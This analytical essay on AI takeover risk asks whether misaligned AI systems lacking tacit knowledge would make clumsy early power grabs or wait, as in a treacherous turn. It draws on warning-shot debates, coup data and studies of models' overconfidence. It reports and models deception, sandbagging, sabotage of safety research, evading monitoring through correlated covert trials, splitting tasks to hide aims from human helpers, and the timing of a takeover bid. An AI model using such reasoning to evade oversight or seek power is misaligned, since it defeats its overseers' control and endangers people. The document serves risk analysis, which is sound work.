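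An AI that gains skill through practice doesn't automatically gain power. Grace notes that the owners of AI systems will probably keep the money the systems earn. People may also deny AI systems legal rights and prefer humans for work where trust matters. An AI in that position would be very well informed but have no savings or vote, and people could stop using it at any time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI advisers even if no AI ever tried to take it. People influence economies and states partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. As AI systems take over more of the work, companies and governments depend less on people, and voting and consumer choice may become a formality. Each step can look sensible by itself. For example, a ministry replaces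 some analysts with an AI that gives better advice, and a minister who ignores the advice does worse than a rival who follows it. After enough such steps, institutions might run smoothly while no longer serving human interests, and people might have no means left to change them.

If this happened, the knowledge gap would offer little protection. AI systems would learn the practical side of government by doing the work, and they would already be in place by the time they were good at it. Critics of takeover stories had a different danger in mind, since this argument involves no AI trying to gain influence against its developers' wishes. But it does suggest that an AI's inability to seize power is no guarantee that humans will stay in charge.

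Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind show a society sliding towards disaster almost unopposed. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real people also organise against a technology, or reject it because they feel it is being forced on them. Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the AI arrives. This criticism is fair and makes an unopposed slide look unlikely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Where people did resist, someone would have to outmanoeuvre them for the slide to continue, so skills such as holding a coalition together would become important again.

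### Borrowing other people's skill

An AI might not need a skill itself if it could work through people who had it, as Cortés did with his interpreter, Malintzin. Grace mentions that a factory's owner can use the intellectual work of the people who built it without being able to explain any of it. An AI that ran a company, or advised the person who did, could similarly use the skills of the company's lawyers, lobbyists and sales staff. It could tell them what it wanted and leave them to work out whom to call.

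Borrowing tacit knowledge from advisers still takes some judgement, because the AI has to tell which advisers are good and which only sound convincing. It might lack that skill, although it could check advisers' records or pay a second adviser to review the first. It also needs money or authority to get their help. Cortés could offer his allies a war against a ruler they hated, but an AI whose owners keep its earnings would have to persuade people, cheat them, or spend somebody else's budget.

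The people helping an AI can also become suspicious. A lobbyist would have no reason to question a client who wanted to delay a new rule on data centres, because clients often want things like that. But the lobbyist might start asking questions if the client wanted to make it illegal to switch off a particular AI system. The AI could divide the work so that each person saw only a harmless part, much as most workers at Oak Ridge did, but then nobody could advise it on how to combine the parts.

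### What more copies cannot speed up

Experience produces good judgement only under certain conditions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed on two. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the learner needs plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally can't, and often become confident without becoming accurate.

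The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if they give accurate feedback and "wicked" if they mislead. He described a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case looked like a correct prediction.

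Political work has some of each. A negotiator finds out within days whether the other side accepted her offer. She may not find out for years whether she was right to trust them, and she never learns what would have happened if she had walked away. A model trained on the experience of many copies has an advantage when a pattern is real but faint. A single negotiator would hardly ever notice a warning sign that appears in one negotiation out of a thousand, but a model trained on a million negotiations could detect it. When the feedback misleads every copy in the same way, as it misled Hogarth's physician, adding copies only makes the model more confident in the wrong method.

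Copies are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes, and many of them will be working in the same conditions. If the results of any two trials have correlation ρ, then N trials reveal as much about the average result as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand trials are worth about ten, and no number of extra copies can raise the figure above that.

Copies also have to wait for real-world results. Suppose an AI is learning to put together political deals, and it takes three months to see whether a deal holds. If each new approach depends on the results of the last one, eight rounds of learning take two years, however many copies the developer runs. A million copies can try far more variations in each round and might therefore need fewer rounds, but each round still takes three months.

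Copying saves the most time when skill comes from seeing many cases whose lessons don't build on one another, and much less when it comes from repeatedly changing course. If each deal takes three months, someone who can handle ten at a time needs ten years to see how 400 turn out, while 400 copies can do it in three months. Even the slower kind of learning isn't very slow, since two years would be a short apprenticeship for a politician.

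### Practising in secret

An AI can practise openly only what its owners want it to do. A takeover might also require it to evade its developers' monitoring or turn officials against their own government, and few employers would knowingly let it practise either. To learn them, it would have to experiment without permission, and any experiment might expose it.

If people notice each trial with probability d, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials go unnoticed is (1 − d)ⁿ. For 50 trials, this is about 8 per cent if d is 5 per cent, and about 61 per cent if d is 1 per cent. These values of d are only illustrations, and the true value would differ greatly between, say, a slightly misleading email and an attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside computer.

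Trials by copies of one system would not really be independent. At one extreme, a single blind spot in the monitoring might hide either all the trials or none of them. Fifty trials would then be no riskier than one, and with d at 5 per cent they would all go unnoticed 95 per cent of the time. In a milder case, an AI runs all 50 trials at one company, which is equally likely to have good monitoring (d = 9 per cent) or poor monitoring (d = 1 per cent). The average d is still 5 per cent, but the chance that every trial goes unnoticed is about 31 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if the trials were independent.

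This kind of correlation therefore makes it easier for an AI to avoid discovery altogether, but it also makes any discovery much more damaging to the AI. Copies share weights and habits, and perhaps a common set of notes, so people who notice one trial can use the logs to find all the others.

This calculation does not apply to lawful practice, because being seen does the AI no harm. A manager who watches it negotiate badly will probably give it advice. It can take part in ten thousand supervised negotiations without arousing suspicion, and most of what it learns would be just as useful for purposes its owners never intended.

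### Rehearsing a takeover

Human plotters have used lawful preparation in this way. The Greek colonels who seized power in April 1967 used a NATO contingency plan that the army had prepared for a communist uprising. An AI could similarly learn logistics, persuasion and computer security through its ordinary work. But the colonels could also study what had gone wrong in many earlier coups, in Greece and elsewhere, whereas an AI trying to take control from humans permanently would have no earlier cases to learn from.

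An AI also couldn't easily rehearse taking power. A full rehearsal in the real world would be an actual attempt. A smaller version, such as gaining control of one company, would leave out the reactions of governments and armies, and might provoke them. A simulation would have to predict how millions of frightened people would respond to something unprecedented, and its builders would have no real case to check it against. Practising the parts separately wouldn't solve this, because much of the difficulty would lie in how opponents responded once they saw several parts happening together.

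Lack of rehearsal is a serious problem for any plan in which many untested parts have to work together the first time. It is less of a problem for an AI that advances by small steps, each ordinary and useful in itself, because the AI can see how each step turns out before taking the next. Gradual disempowerment would need no rehearsal, because in that scenario nobody is carrying out a plan.

### Which skills each route reaches

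An AI working at an institution could probably learn its unwritten rules fairly quickly, because it would hear many of them and could pass them to other copies in notes. Learning whom to trust would take longer. Copies could share records of broken promises, but to recognise a hollow assurance, a model needs many examples where it later learns, perhaps after a year, whether the person kept their word. Paid work combined with further training could supply these examples. Simulation adds little to either skill and is more useful for general bargaining technique.

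Good timing is harder to learn by any of these routes. Moments when a bold move would succeed are rare and differ from one another, and someone who lets one pass never finds out what acting would have achieved. Experienced advisers face the same difficulty, so an AI could learn less from them, but its human rivals would have no great advantage either.

An AI could practise holding a coalition together in paid work, or leave the job to people who are good at it, as long as the partners know roughly what the coalition is for. Practice would be much harder to get with partners who would leave or call the police if they understood the aim. Human conspirators sometimes keep such partners together, and an AI could learn from their memoirs and trials. But most conspirators have been able to promise their followers a place in the new order. An AI that meant to take power from humans permanently would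 have to lie about that or find people who didn't mind.

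## The case that early attempts would be clumsy and visible

An AI that can't rehearse a takeover, and can practise evading its developers only by doing it, will probably make mistakes at first. Some researchers find this reassuring. If AI systems start seeking power before they are good at it, people may catch them while they are still easy to switch off, and may learn that something is wrong with how developers train them.

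Carlsmith argues that weaker systems are easier to correct, and that they are also more likely to misbehave where people will notice, because foreseeing what people will notice takes skill. He compares early attempts at deception to children's lies, which adults easily spot.

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean an episode in which a comparatively weak system seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, and people notice and correct it. The system must have strategic awareness, so a language model that merely gives false information doesn't count. The episode can happen in a laboratory, where researchers may try to provoke it under controlled conditions. Typical examples would be an AI lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment or taking resources without permission.

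Carlsmith would prefer such warnings to come early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to work out what went wrong. But they can't come arbitrarily early. The most worrying behaviour is acting well in tests while planning to seek power in deployment, and an AI can do that only if it understands itself, its developers and the difference between a test and deployment.

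Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected gradual AI progress to give people enough warning. He argued in a 2020 interview that if misaligned goals are a real problem, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same alarming way, and would have time to look for a solution. He acknowledged that there were no examples yet. Researchers have since found large models deceiving people, scheming and avoiding shutdown, according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. These findings provide at least some of the warning Garfinkel expected.

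*Treacherous Turn* quotes a related argument that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. He thought a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. An AI with bad values would therefore slip up early, which is now called a "sordid stumble". This seems right for an AI that has to lie constantly, but one that did honest work almost all the time would have very few lies to keep consistent.

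Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a visible failure either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models come to influence social and economic life and people's decisions. Such a change might never produce a single alarming event. Carlsmith also warns that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, because an AI needs much the same understanding to see why power is useful as it does to see the consequences of being caught.

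The knowledge gap could lengthen that period. Any AI that has read some history will have learned that plotters should hide, but it may not have learned that one accountant in a particular firm checks every invoice by hand, or that colleagues there will find a Friday request odd. That knowledge is local and mostly unwritten, so an AI could try hard to hide and still do it badly.

### Embezzlers, deserters and failed takeovers

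In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected many AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that looked like malice, and then to cover it up. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Such failures would be rare relative to the number of systems in use, but a few would make headlines, and most people would see that there was a serious problem. He gave perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would all be so set on taking over the world that nothing frightening would happen before a takeover attempt.

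Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work on the conquistadors appeared earlier, debated the question with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. They distinguished strong warning shots, in which an AI tries to take over and fails, from weak ones, in which it does lesser harm, such as fraud or a break-in. Kokotajlo thought weak warning shots were likely but would make people only moderately more cautious, whereas a strong one would have a large effect. Shah thought even weak ones would make people much more cautious, unless they were already very cautious.

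Shah also gave probabilities for warning shots of increasing severity:

| Severity | Shah's examples | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor harm, mostly bad publicity and lost trust | An assistant pretends that it can't use a scheduling tool; a cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Acts comparable to crimes | An AI running a company embezzles money or sets up a Ponzi scheme | 90% |
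| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its own users and designers | 60% |
| Failed takeover attempt | An AI tries and fails to release a deadly engineered pandemic, or to arrange coups in several major governments at once | 20% |

For these figures, Shah assumed that AI abilities would not suddenly jump, and that developers would still not have solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems able to do that much damage on purpose were doing a significant amount of work. So the table does not give his overall forecast. If there were a 50 per cent chance that both conditions would hold, and major damage of this kind wouldn't happen otherwise, the 60 per cent would become 30.

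Shah was unsure of the last figure. A failed takeover attempt seemed unlikely to him, but he didn't want to give an extreme number. He excluded attempts that only other AI systems could stop, because humans would by then have lost meaningful control.

The higher figures are also weaker evidence for clumsiness than they seem, because Shah was mainly thinking of AI systems that successfully deceive people. If an AI talks a chief executive into handing over the company's money, the fraud has worked, and the company finds out only because the money is gone. Shah expected such cases because people deceive one another all the time without first being able to take over the world, and he saw no reason for AI systems to be different. That is a good reason to expect AI crime, but it is little evidence about whether an early attempt at something much bigger would fail in public.

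*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game character who charges into battle before his team is ready, argues that a buggy or mediocre AI could attack humanity and fail. Accounts of AI takeover usually focus on the most capable system because a weaker one could not win, but a failed attack could still frighten governments into cooperating and so ruin the plans of more capable systems that were waiting. On this view, people would get no warning only if nearly all dangerous AI systems were patient.

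The argument is strongest if developers build many different systems. If 20 dangerous models each had an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking too early, the chance that at least one did so would be about 88 per cent. If all 20 were variants of one model and behaved alike, that chance could be as low as 10 per cent.

### Reasons to move too soon

Developers now retrain and replace their models often, which gives an AI with its own aims less time to pursue them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI with less than about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, and it can't count on them to share its goals. Developers could make shared goals even less likely by changing the training data between models.

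An AI whose developers are about to replace it loses little by trying to gain power at poor odds, as the earlier comparison between trying and waiting showed. An attempt with a 3 per cent chance of success will fail 97 times in 100, even if the AI judged that chance correctly.

However, an AI with little time left need not do anything conspicuous. Redwood Research's list of options includes writing insecure code and doing deliberately poor safety research, both of which might help a later AI to take over, as well as more conspicuous options such as hacking the AI company, running unauthorised copies inside it and working with spies. In its fictional example, a model that knows it is too weak to seize power sabotages research that might expose it, and its developers never find out. Redwood Research suggests offering to spend money on such a model's interests if it reveals its misalignment.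 People would then get a warning without anything having gone wrong.

The second reason to expect premature attempts is that AI abilities are very uneven. A model can be better than most professionals at programming and poor at something that an office junior does easily. Suppose a plan needs five separate skills, and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of doing its part well in four of them but only a 20 per cent chance in the fifth, which is keeping human allies on side. The plan then works with probability

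0.95⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.16.

An AI that assumed it was as good with allies as with everything else would estimate its chance of success at 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If it needed at least a 60 per cent chance of success to act, it would go ahead and fail about five times in six.

This kind of error seems quite likely where the missing skill is tacit, because the AI may get no explicit signal when an ally starts to lose patience. The AI may also lack knowledge of its own situation. It might, for instance, cut the power to a data centre without realising that it was running there.

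Uneven ability could also make attempts harder to detect, since a model might be best at hiding. If it then misjudged its allies, its plans would fail without being exposed. Some of the people who took the danger most seriously in 2020 also thought rash attempts were unlikely. Kokotajlo gave a probability of about 5 per cent to the scenario in which an AI capable enough to frighten people, but not to win, tried to escape and take over anyway.

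### What failed coups show

Human beings try to seize power before they are ready, and many of their attempts fail. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader illegally. In 227 of them the plotters held power for at least seven days, which the paper counts as success. The other 230 failed, including the Soviet coup of 1991, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own definitions and covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt.

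Coup plotters who had spent their careers inside a state, and who risked prison or execution, still failed about half the time. An AI with less experience would not necessarily do worse, because the failure rate may depend on when plotters choose to act. In the theoretical model in Francesco Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026), plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate then reflects how good the odds must be before plotters will act, and is very weak evidence of how hard governments are to overthrow. If plotters usually act once they have an even chance, about half of them will fail in both strong and weak states.

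This would explain why the success rate has stayed near one half while coups have become much rarer. It also means the rate can't simply carry over to AI. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might accept far worse odds than a colonel with a secure career, and so fail far more often, while one that expects to stay in use for years might demand better odds than any colonel would.

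Military rank is a better guide to the effects of inexperience or a weak position. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found that coups by leading officers are much more likely to succeed than those from the lower and middle ranks, but junior officers keep attempting them.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh uses interviews with officers who had lived through coups in Ghana to explain the generals' advantage. Most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, so each tried to guess what the others would do. On this account, a coup succeeds when its leaders make everyone believe that it has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to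 Australian Outlook. Generals can do this more easily because they have the connections to control what other officers hear.

In the Soviet coup, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that many soldiers were deserting, and the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey. They called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

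Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre and for some hours seemed to be winning over undecided colleagues. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but the president addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

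If either Singh or Orbach is right, a successful coup depends on knowledge that an AI might lack. Plotters have to know whose decision the other officers are watching, which bluff they will believe, and which authority nobody will defy. An AI without contacts in the army would be more like the lieutenants in Tokyo than like a general. It might well misjudge these things, and people who misjudged them have often gone ahead with their coups.

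The record can't show how often failed attempts go unnoticed, though. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, so every failure in their data is visible by definition. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Coups also have to become public to succeed, because officers won't join the winning side unless they know about it. But an AI's failed attempt to borrow a password or win over one employee might leave very little trace.

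The figures also don't show how often an AI would attempt to seize power. According to *coups and regimes*, which uses an updated version of Powell and Thyne's data, coup attempts occurred in only about 4 per cent of country-years (one country observed for one year). Nobody knows how many officers in the other 96 per cent wanted to seize power but decided against it.

### From failure to warning

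For a clumsy attempt to protect anyone, five things have to happen:

1. An AI makes an attempt.
2. The attempt fails.
3. People notice it.
4. They recognise it as power-seeking.
5. They act on what they have learned.

The chance that all five happen is the product of the chance of each, given the earlier ones. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of making an attempt and a 95 per cent chance of failing if it does, and that people then have a 60 per cent chance of noticing the failure, a 50 per cent chance of recognising it and a 50 per cent chance of acting on it. The product is about 7 per cent. If the AI were so inept that it was certain to fail, the product would rise only to 7.5 per cent.

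An inept AI is likely to fail if it tries to gain power, but ineptitude doesn't give it a reason to try, and an AI that knows it is inept might wait.

Clumsiness can make an attempt easier to notice, but only if someone is watching the right place. For example, if an AI approached an employee with an unconvincing offer, the attempt might fail because the employee took it for spam and deleted it, and the developers would never hear of it.

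Power-seeking may be harder to recognize in a clumsier AI. Software goes wrong every day, and a feeble attempt to gain power can look just like an ordinary fault. If a model copies files to a server where they don't belong, an engineer will probably suspect a configuration error, and will usually be right. Shah's list of minor warning shots that had already happened included a robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball by moving in front of it. He described the reaction to such cases as roughly "well of course that happened", with little increase in caution.

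Repeated failures would help people notice a pattern, but people would not interpret each failure afresh. An engineering team that has blamed ten strange file transfers on a bug will probably blame the eleventh on the same bug.

Elaborate attempts are the easiest to recognise, because forged approvals, a hidden copy of the model and a payment to a stranger would be hard to explain as a bug. But an AI that could organise all that would no longer be very clumsy, and people would have less room for error in stopping it. However badly the AI bungled the attempt, any lasting fix to the cause would depend on companies and governments.

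## The case that an inexpert AI would wait instead

An AI that knows it would bungle a bid for power may not make one. It could do the work people give it, behave well, and put off any attempt until its chances improve. People would then never see the clumsy failures that might have warned them.

Nick Bostrom described the extreme version of this in *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates with people, and does so better as it grows more intelligent. Once it is too strong to stop, it starts pursuing its own goals without warning. According to *Treacherous Turn*, the AI's behaviour changes because a weak agent gains most from trade and good behaviour, while a strong one can take what it wants and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Before the turn, people would probably conclude, wrongly, that smarter AIs are safer, because for years each cleverer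 version would have looked safer than the last.

Bostrom's AI doesn't have to care about its own survival. If it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals, it might let them switch it off. It might even malfunction on purpose to convince them they had learned something valuable. The AI also doesn't have to be plotting from the start. If it were told to make its sponsor happy, it might please him in ordinary ways for years, until it worked out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

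Good behaviour by today's language models is weak evidence for or against the idea that an inexpert AI would wait, because an AI waiting to seek power would look much like a trustworthy one at this stage. Some critics think these models count against the idea, since they are general-purpose systems that mostly do what people want and don't seem to be biding their time.

### Three skills that may not arrive together

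Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought an AI that wanted to take over could wait until it was able to win. He also expected developers to deploy many nearly identical systems, so that either all of them would turn on people together or none would. He thought a developer who replaced one deceptive system would probably install another with similar aims.

Shah objected that Hubinger's argument required AI systems to jump suddenly from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. Kokotajlo defended the argument by separating three skills that can each improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is able to take over yet. If an AI learns to deceive people and judge its own chances before it is able to take over, it will hide its aims and wait until it is likely to win, so the first takeover attempt that people see will probably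 succeed.

Suppose an AI's true chance of taking over starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year, and the AI will act once it believes the chance is 60 per cent. If it judges its chances correctly, it acts in year six and fails 40 per cent of the time. If it always overrates them by 40 points, it acts in year two and fails 80 per cent of the time. Neither case involves a sudden jump in its true chance. Even the AI with perfect judgement often fails, so Kokotajlo's conclusion that the first attempt succeeds applies to an AI that can wait until it is almost certain of winning.

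Kokotajlo used the analogy of a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize the ship keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and enough of them know that the others feel the same way. There is no series of small failed mutinies first, even though neither the crew's skill nor their disloyalty has changed suddenly.

Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover attempt before a successful one, but he didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future. He still expected people to learn of the danger from lesser deceptions. Kokotajlo replied that lesser crimes also have consequences for the AI. If an AI tricked a chief executive out of the company's money, she would try to recover the money and would at least shut the AI down. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that used the money to place a copy of itself in North Korea, or one with a goal so short-term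 that what happened afterwards wouldn't matter.

The analogy also assumes that an AI could judge its chances of success, which is in doubt. Mutineers can judge theirs because they have lived on the ship for months and know which officer the crew would follow and how angry the cook really is. An AI may lack this sort of tacit knowledge, like a passenger who boarded last week and is more likely to misjudge the crew's mood.

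### The range in which an attempt would frighten people and fail

Kokotajlo also thought that only AIs within a very narrow range of ability could do enough damage to frighten people but would still fail if they tried to take over. He imagined an AI about as clever as a very able politician. It escaped and took over North Korea, but people stopped it before it got any further. He found such stories implausible, partly because he expected AI systems to pass through this range quickly and thought a system within it would probably realise that it couldn't yet take over, and wait.

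Paul Christiano asked whether Kokotajlo thought the same was true of humans. Christiano found the claim plausible if a warning had to involve taking over a country. He did not find it plausible if killing many people or frightening the public was enough, since plenty of humans can do either without being close to able to rule the world.

A knowledge gap probably makes the range wider. An AI might be good enough at hacking to shut down a port but unable to keep the support of three human allies for a month. It could remain in that state for years if its technical skills improved faster than its political ones. That undermines the first half of Kokotajlo's argument, but a wide range produces failures only if systems within it try something, and they might instead recognise their weakness and wait.

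Carlsmith gives a related reason to expect fewer warnings over time. More capable systems are better at predicting which attempts people will catch, even if the systems are no safer. A fall in incidents could therefore mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that the AI systems had become more careful. People might conclude that the earlier incidents came from stupidity rather than bad goals. Penalising an AI for lying may also teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. Christiano similarly thought that people would gradually eliminate the obvious failures, leaving those in which an AI waits.

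Carlsmith thought the period of open misbehaviour could be very short. In a footnote, he says it might not happen at all if AI systems learn early enough to judge whether a particular bid for power would succeed. So his argument, like Kokotajlo's, depends on when AI systems gain this ability.

### Judging a craft one has not learned

Someone who lacks a skill often can't tell how much they are missing. A newcomer to coalitions may think that holding one together mostly takes fair offers, and would need to know more to see what that leaves out. If this is true of AI systems, an AI whose attempt to gain power is likely to fail for lack of tacit knowledge is also likely to try, because it underestimates what it is missing.

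Computing offers a rough parallel. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three language models to predict, from a description alone, whether they would succeed at tasks such as configuring a server. On a set of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

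Seeing the results didn't necessarily help. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B sensibly estimated its chance of success at 18 per cent and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but it then rated 31 of the 32 as successes. This is only an analogy, because small models are worse at many things besides practical know-how, but it shows that poor skill and poor judgement of one's skill can occur together.

People can know that they lack a skill without having any of it. Hardly anyone who has never flown an aeroplane believes they could land one in a storm. A language model has been trained on many accounts of clever newcomers who misjudged a court, a party or an army, and it could infer that it would probably misjudge its own situation too. It could then decide to wait without knowing which mistake it would otherwise make.

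Missing tacit knowledge seems most likely to mislead an AI about whether it is ready to act when it already knows a lot. A model that has read every book on negotiation and negotiated well in simulations has better grounds for confidence than a complete beginner, and for that reason may be more likely to undermine itself by acting too early.

### When waiting pays

How accurate the AI's judgement has to be depends on how much it would lose by waiting. Let p_now be its chance of success if it acts today, p_later its chance if it waits, and s the chance that its goals survive until then, either in the same system or in a successor. It should act now if

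p_now > s × p_later.

This is the earlier comparison between trying and waiting, with failure worth nothing and the alternative worth s × p_later times the value of success. Suppose the true value of p_now is 5 per cent and p_later is 60 per cent:

| What the AI believes p_now is | s | Chance of winning by waiting, s × p_later | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (correct) | 50% | 30% | Waits |
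| 5% (correct) | 5% | 3% | Acts, and fails 95 times in 100 |
| 40% (wrong) | 50% | 30% | Acts, and fails 95 times in 100 |

The AI in the middle row fails even though it has made no mistake, because it has almost nothing to gain by waiting. With these figures, an AI that judges itself correctly will act only if s is below about 8 per cent.

An overconfident AI may still wait. If it doubles its estimates of both p_now and p_later, the comparison comes out the same. An AI that wrongly believed p_now was 40 per cent and that it was certain to win later would wait at s = 50 per cent, because it would see a 40 per cent chance of winning by acting now and a 50 per cent chance by waiting. The dangerous error for the AI is to overrate its present chances by a larger factor than its future ones. A knowledge gap could well cause that error, since an AI that can't see what it is missing won't expect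 to gain much by learning it.

Frequent retraining lowers s, as with the early misaligned systems that Redwood Research considered, but how much depends on what the AI wants. Redwood Research points out that an AI with preferences about itself has no use for a successor whose preferences are about the successor. It also doubts that an AI could give its goals to a successor when its developers had failed to give it theirs. If Hubinger is right that successors will have similar goals by default, s could be quite high even for a system that developers are about to replace. Shah saw no reason why misaligned goals should carry over by default.

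The rule assumes that the AI gets one attempt, that success is worth as much later as now, and that failing is no worse than never trying. If failure brought a penalty, waiting would look better. The rule also leaves out anything else the AI might want, such as a reward for cooperating. An AI's attitude to risk makes no difference when winning and losing are the only outcomes, because it picks the better chance of winning, but it matters a great deal once there is a safe alternative. In the example in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over values rebellion as highly as guaranteed control of half the universe, so people would have to offer it more than that. A risk-averse AI would settle for less.

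To wait, the AI also has to know that it wants power, or will want it later. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers a system that acts as a helpful assistant and can't predict that it will try to take over once people hand it AI safety research. Bostrom's AI with the happy sponsor could be like this. Such a system might turn on people suddenly without having waited, and its developers might discover the danger through testing before the system did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives this idea some support. More advanced models seemed to get better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at knowing which tendencies were their own. Their predictions about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own behaviour.

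### How well AI systems predict their own success

To decide whether to wait, an AI would have to judge its own chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) come closest to testing that judgement in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They first asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

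In the next experiment, a model received nine offers of programming jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 such sequences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed at some early jobs, became more selective, and by the fifth offer was accepting only about half, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no money.

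The models' decisions were approximately rational given what they believed about their chances. They lost money because those beliefs were too optimistic, which is the mistake the AI in the bottom row of the table makes. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved its results by taking fewer jobs, even though it got no better at telling which ones it could do. This suggests that an AI could learn to wait by developing the same general caution from failures at permitted work, where a mistake does it little harm.

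In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

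Two studies of newer models found larger errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked another copy of each model whether the finished work was correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. The researchers discarded 13, mostly because the problems had already been solved or were badly stated, and the model spent about three weeks on the list.

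| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The model solved nine open problems, which is impressive, but it had predicted it would solve about 54. It often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. Part of the error probably arose because the model chose the problems itself. Anyone who picks the most promising items from a long list will tend to pick ones they have overrated. An AI that considered a thousand plans for gaining power and chose the one that looked best would tend to overrate its chosen plan for the same reason.

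The model's forecasts were still useful for ranking. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher forecast about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An AI with this ability would often be right that its chances would be better later than now. To decide whether to wait, it would also have to know how much better, and the forecasting errors matter for that estimate.

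Of the problems to which the model gave its lowest forecasts, averaging 52.5 per cent, only 4.8 per cent were solved. Of those it put in the eighties, averaging 82.5 per cent, 37.5 per cent were solved. Suppose an AI misjudged a bid for power in the same way, with true chances of success of 4.8 per cent now and 37.5 per cent later. It should act now only if s is below 13 per cent, but it would believe it should act now whenever s was below 64 per cent. The higher group contained only eight problems, so these figures are just an illustration. But overconfidence makes an AI move too soon when it exaggerates poor chances more than good ones.

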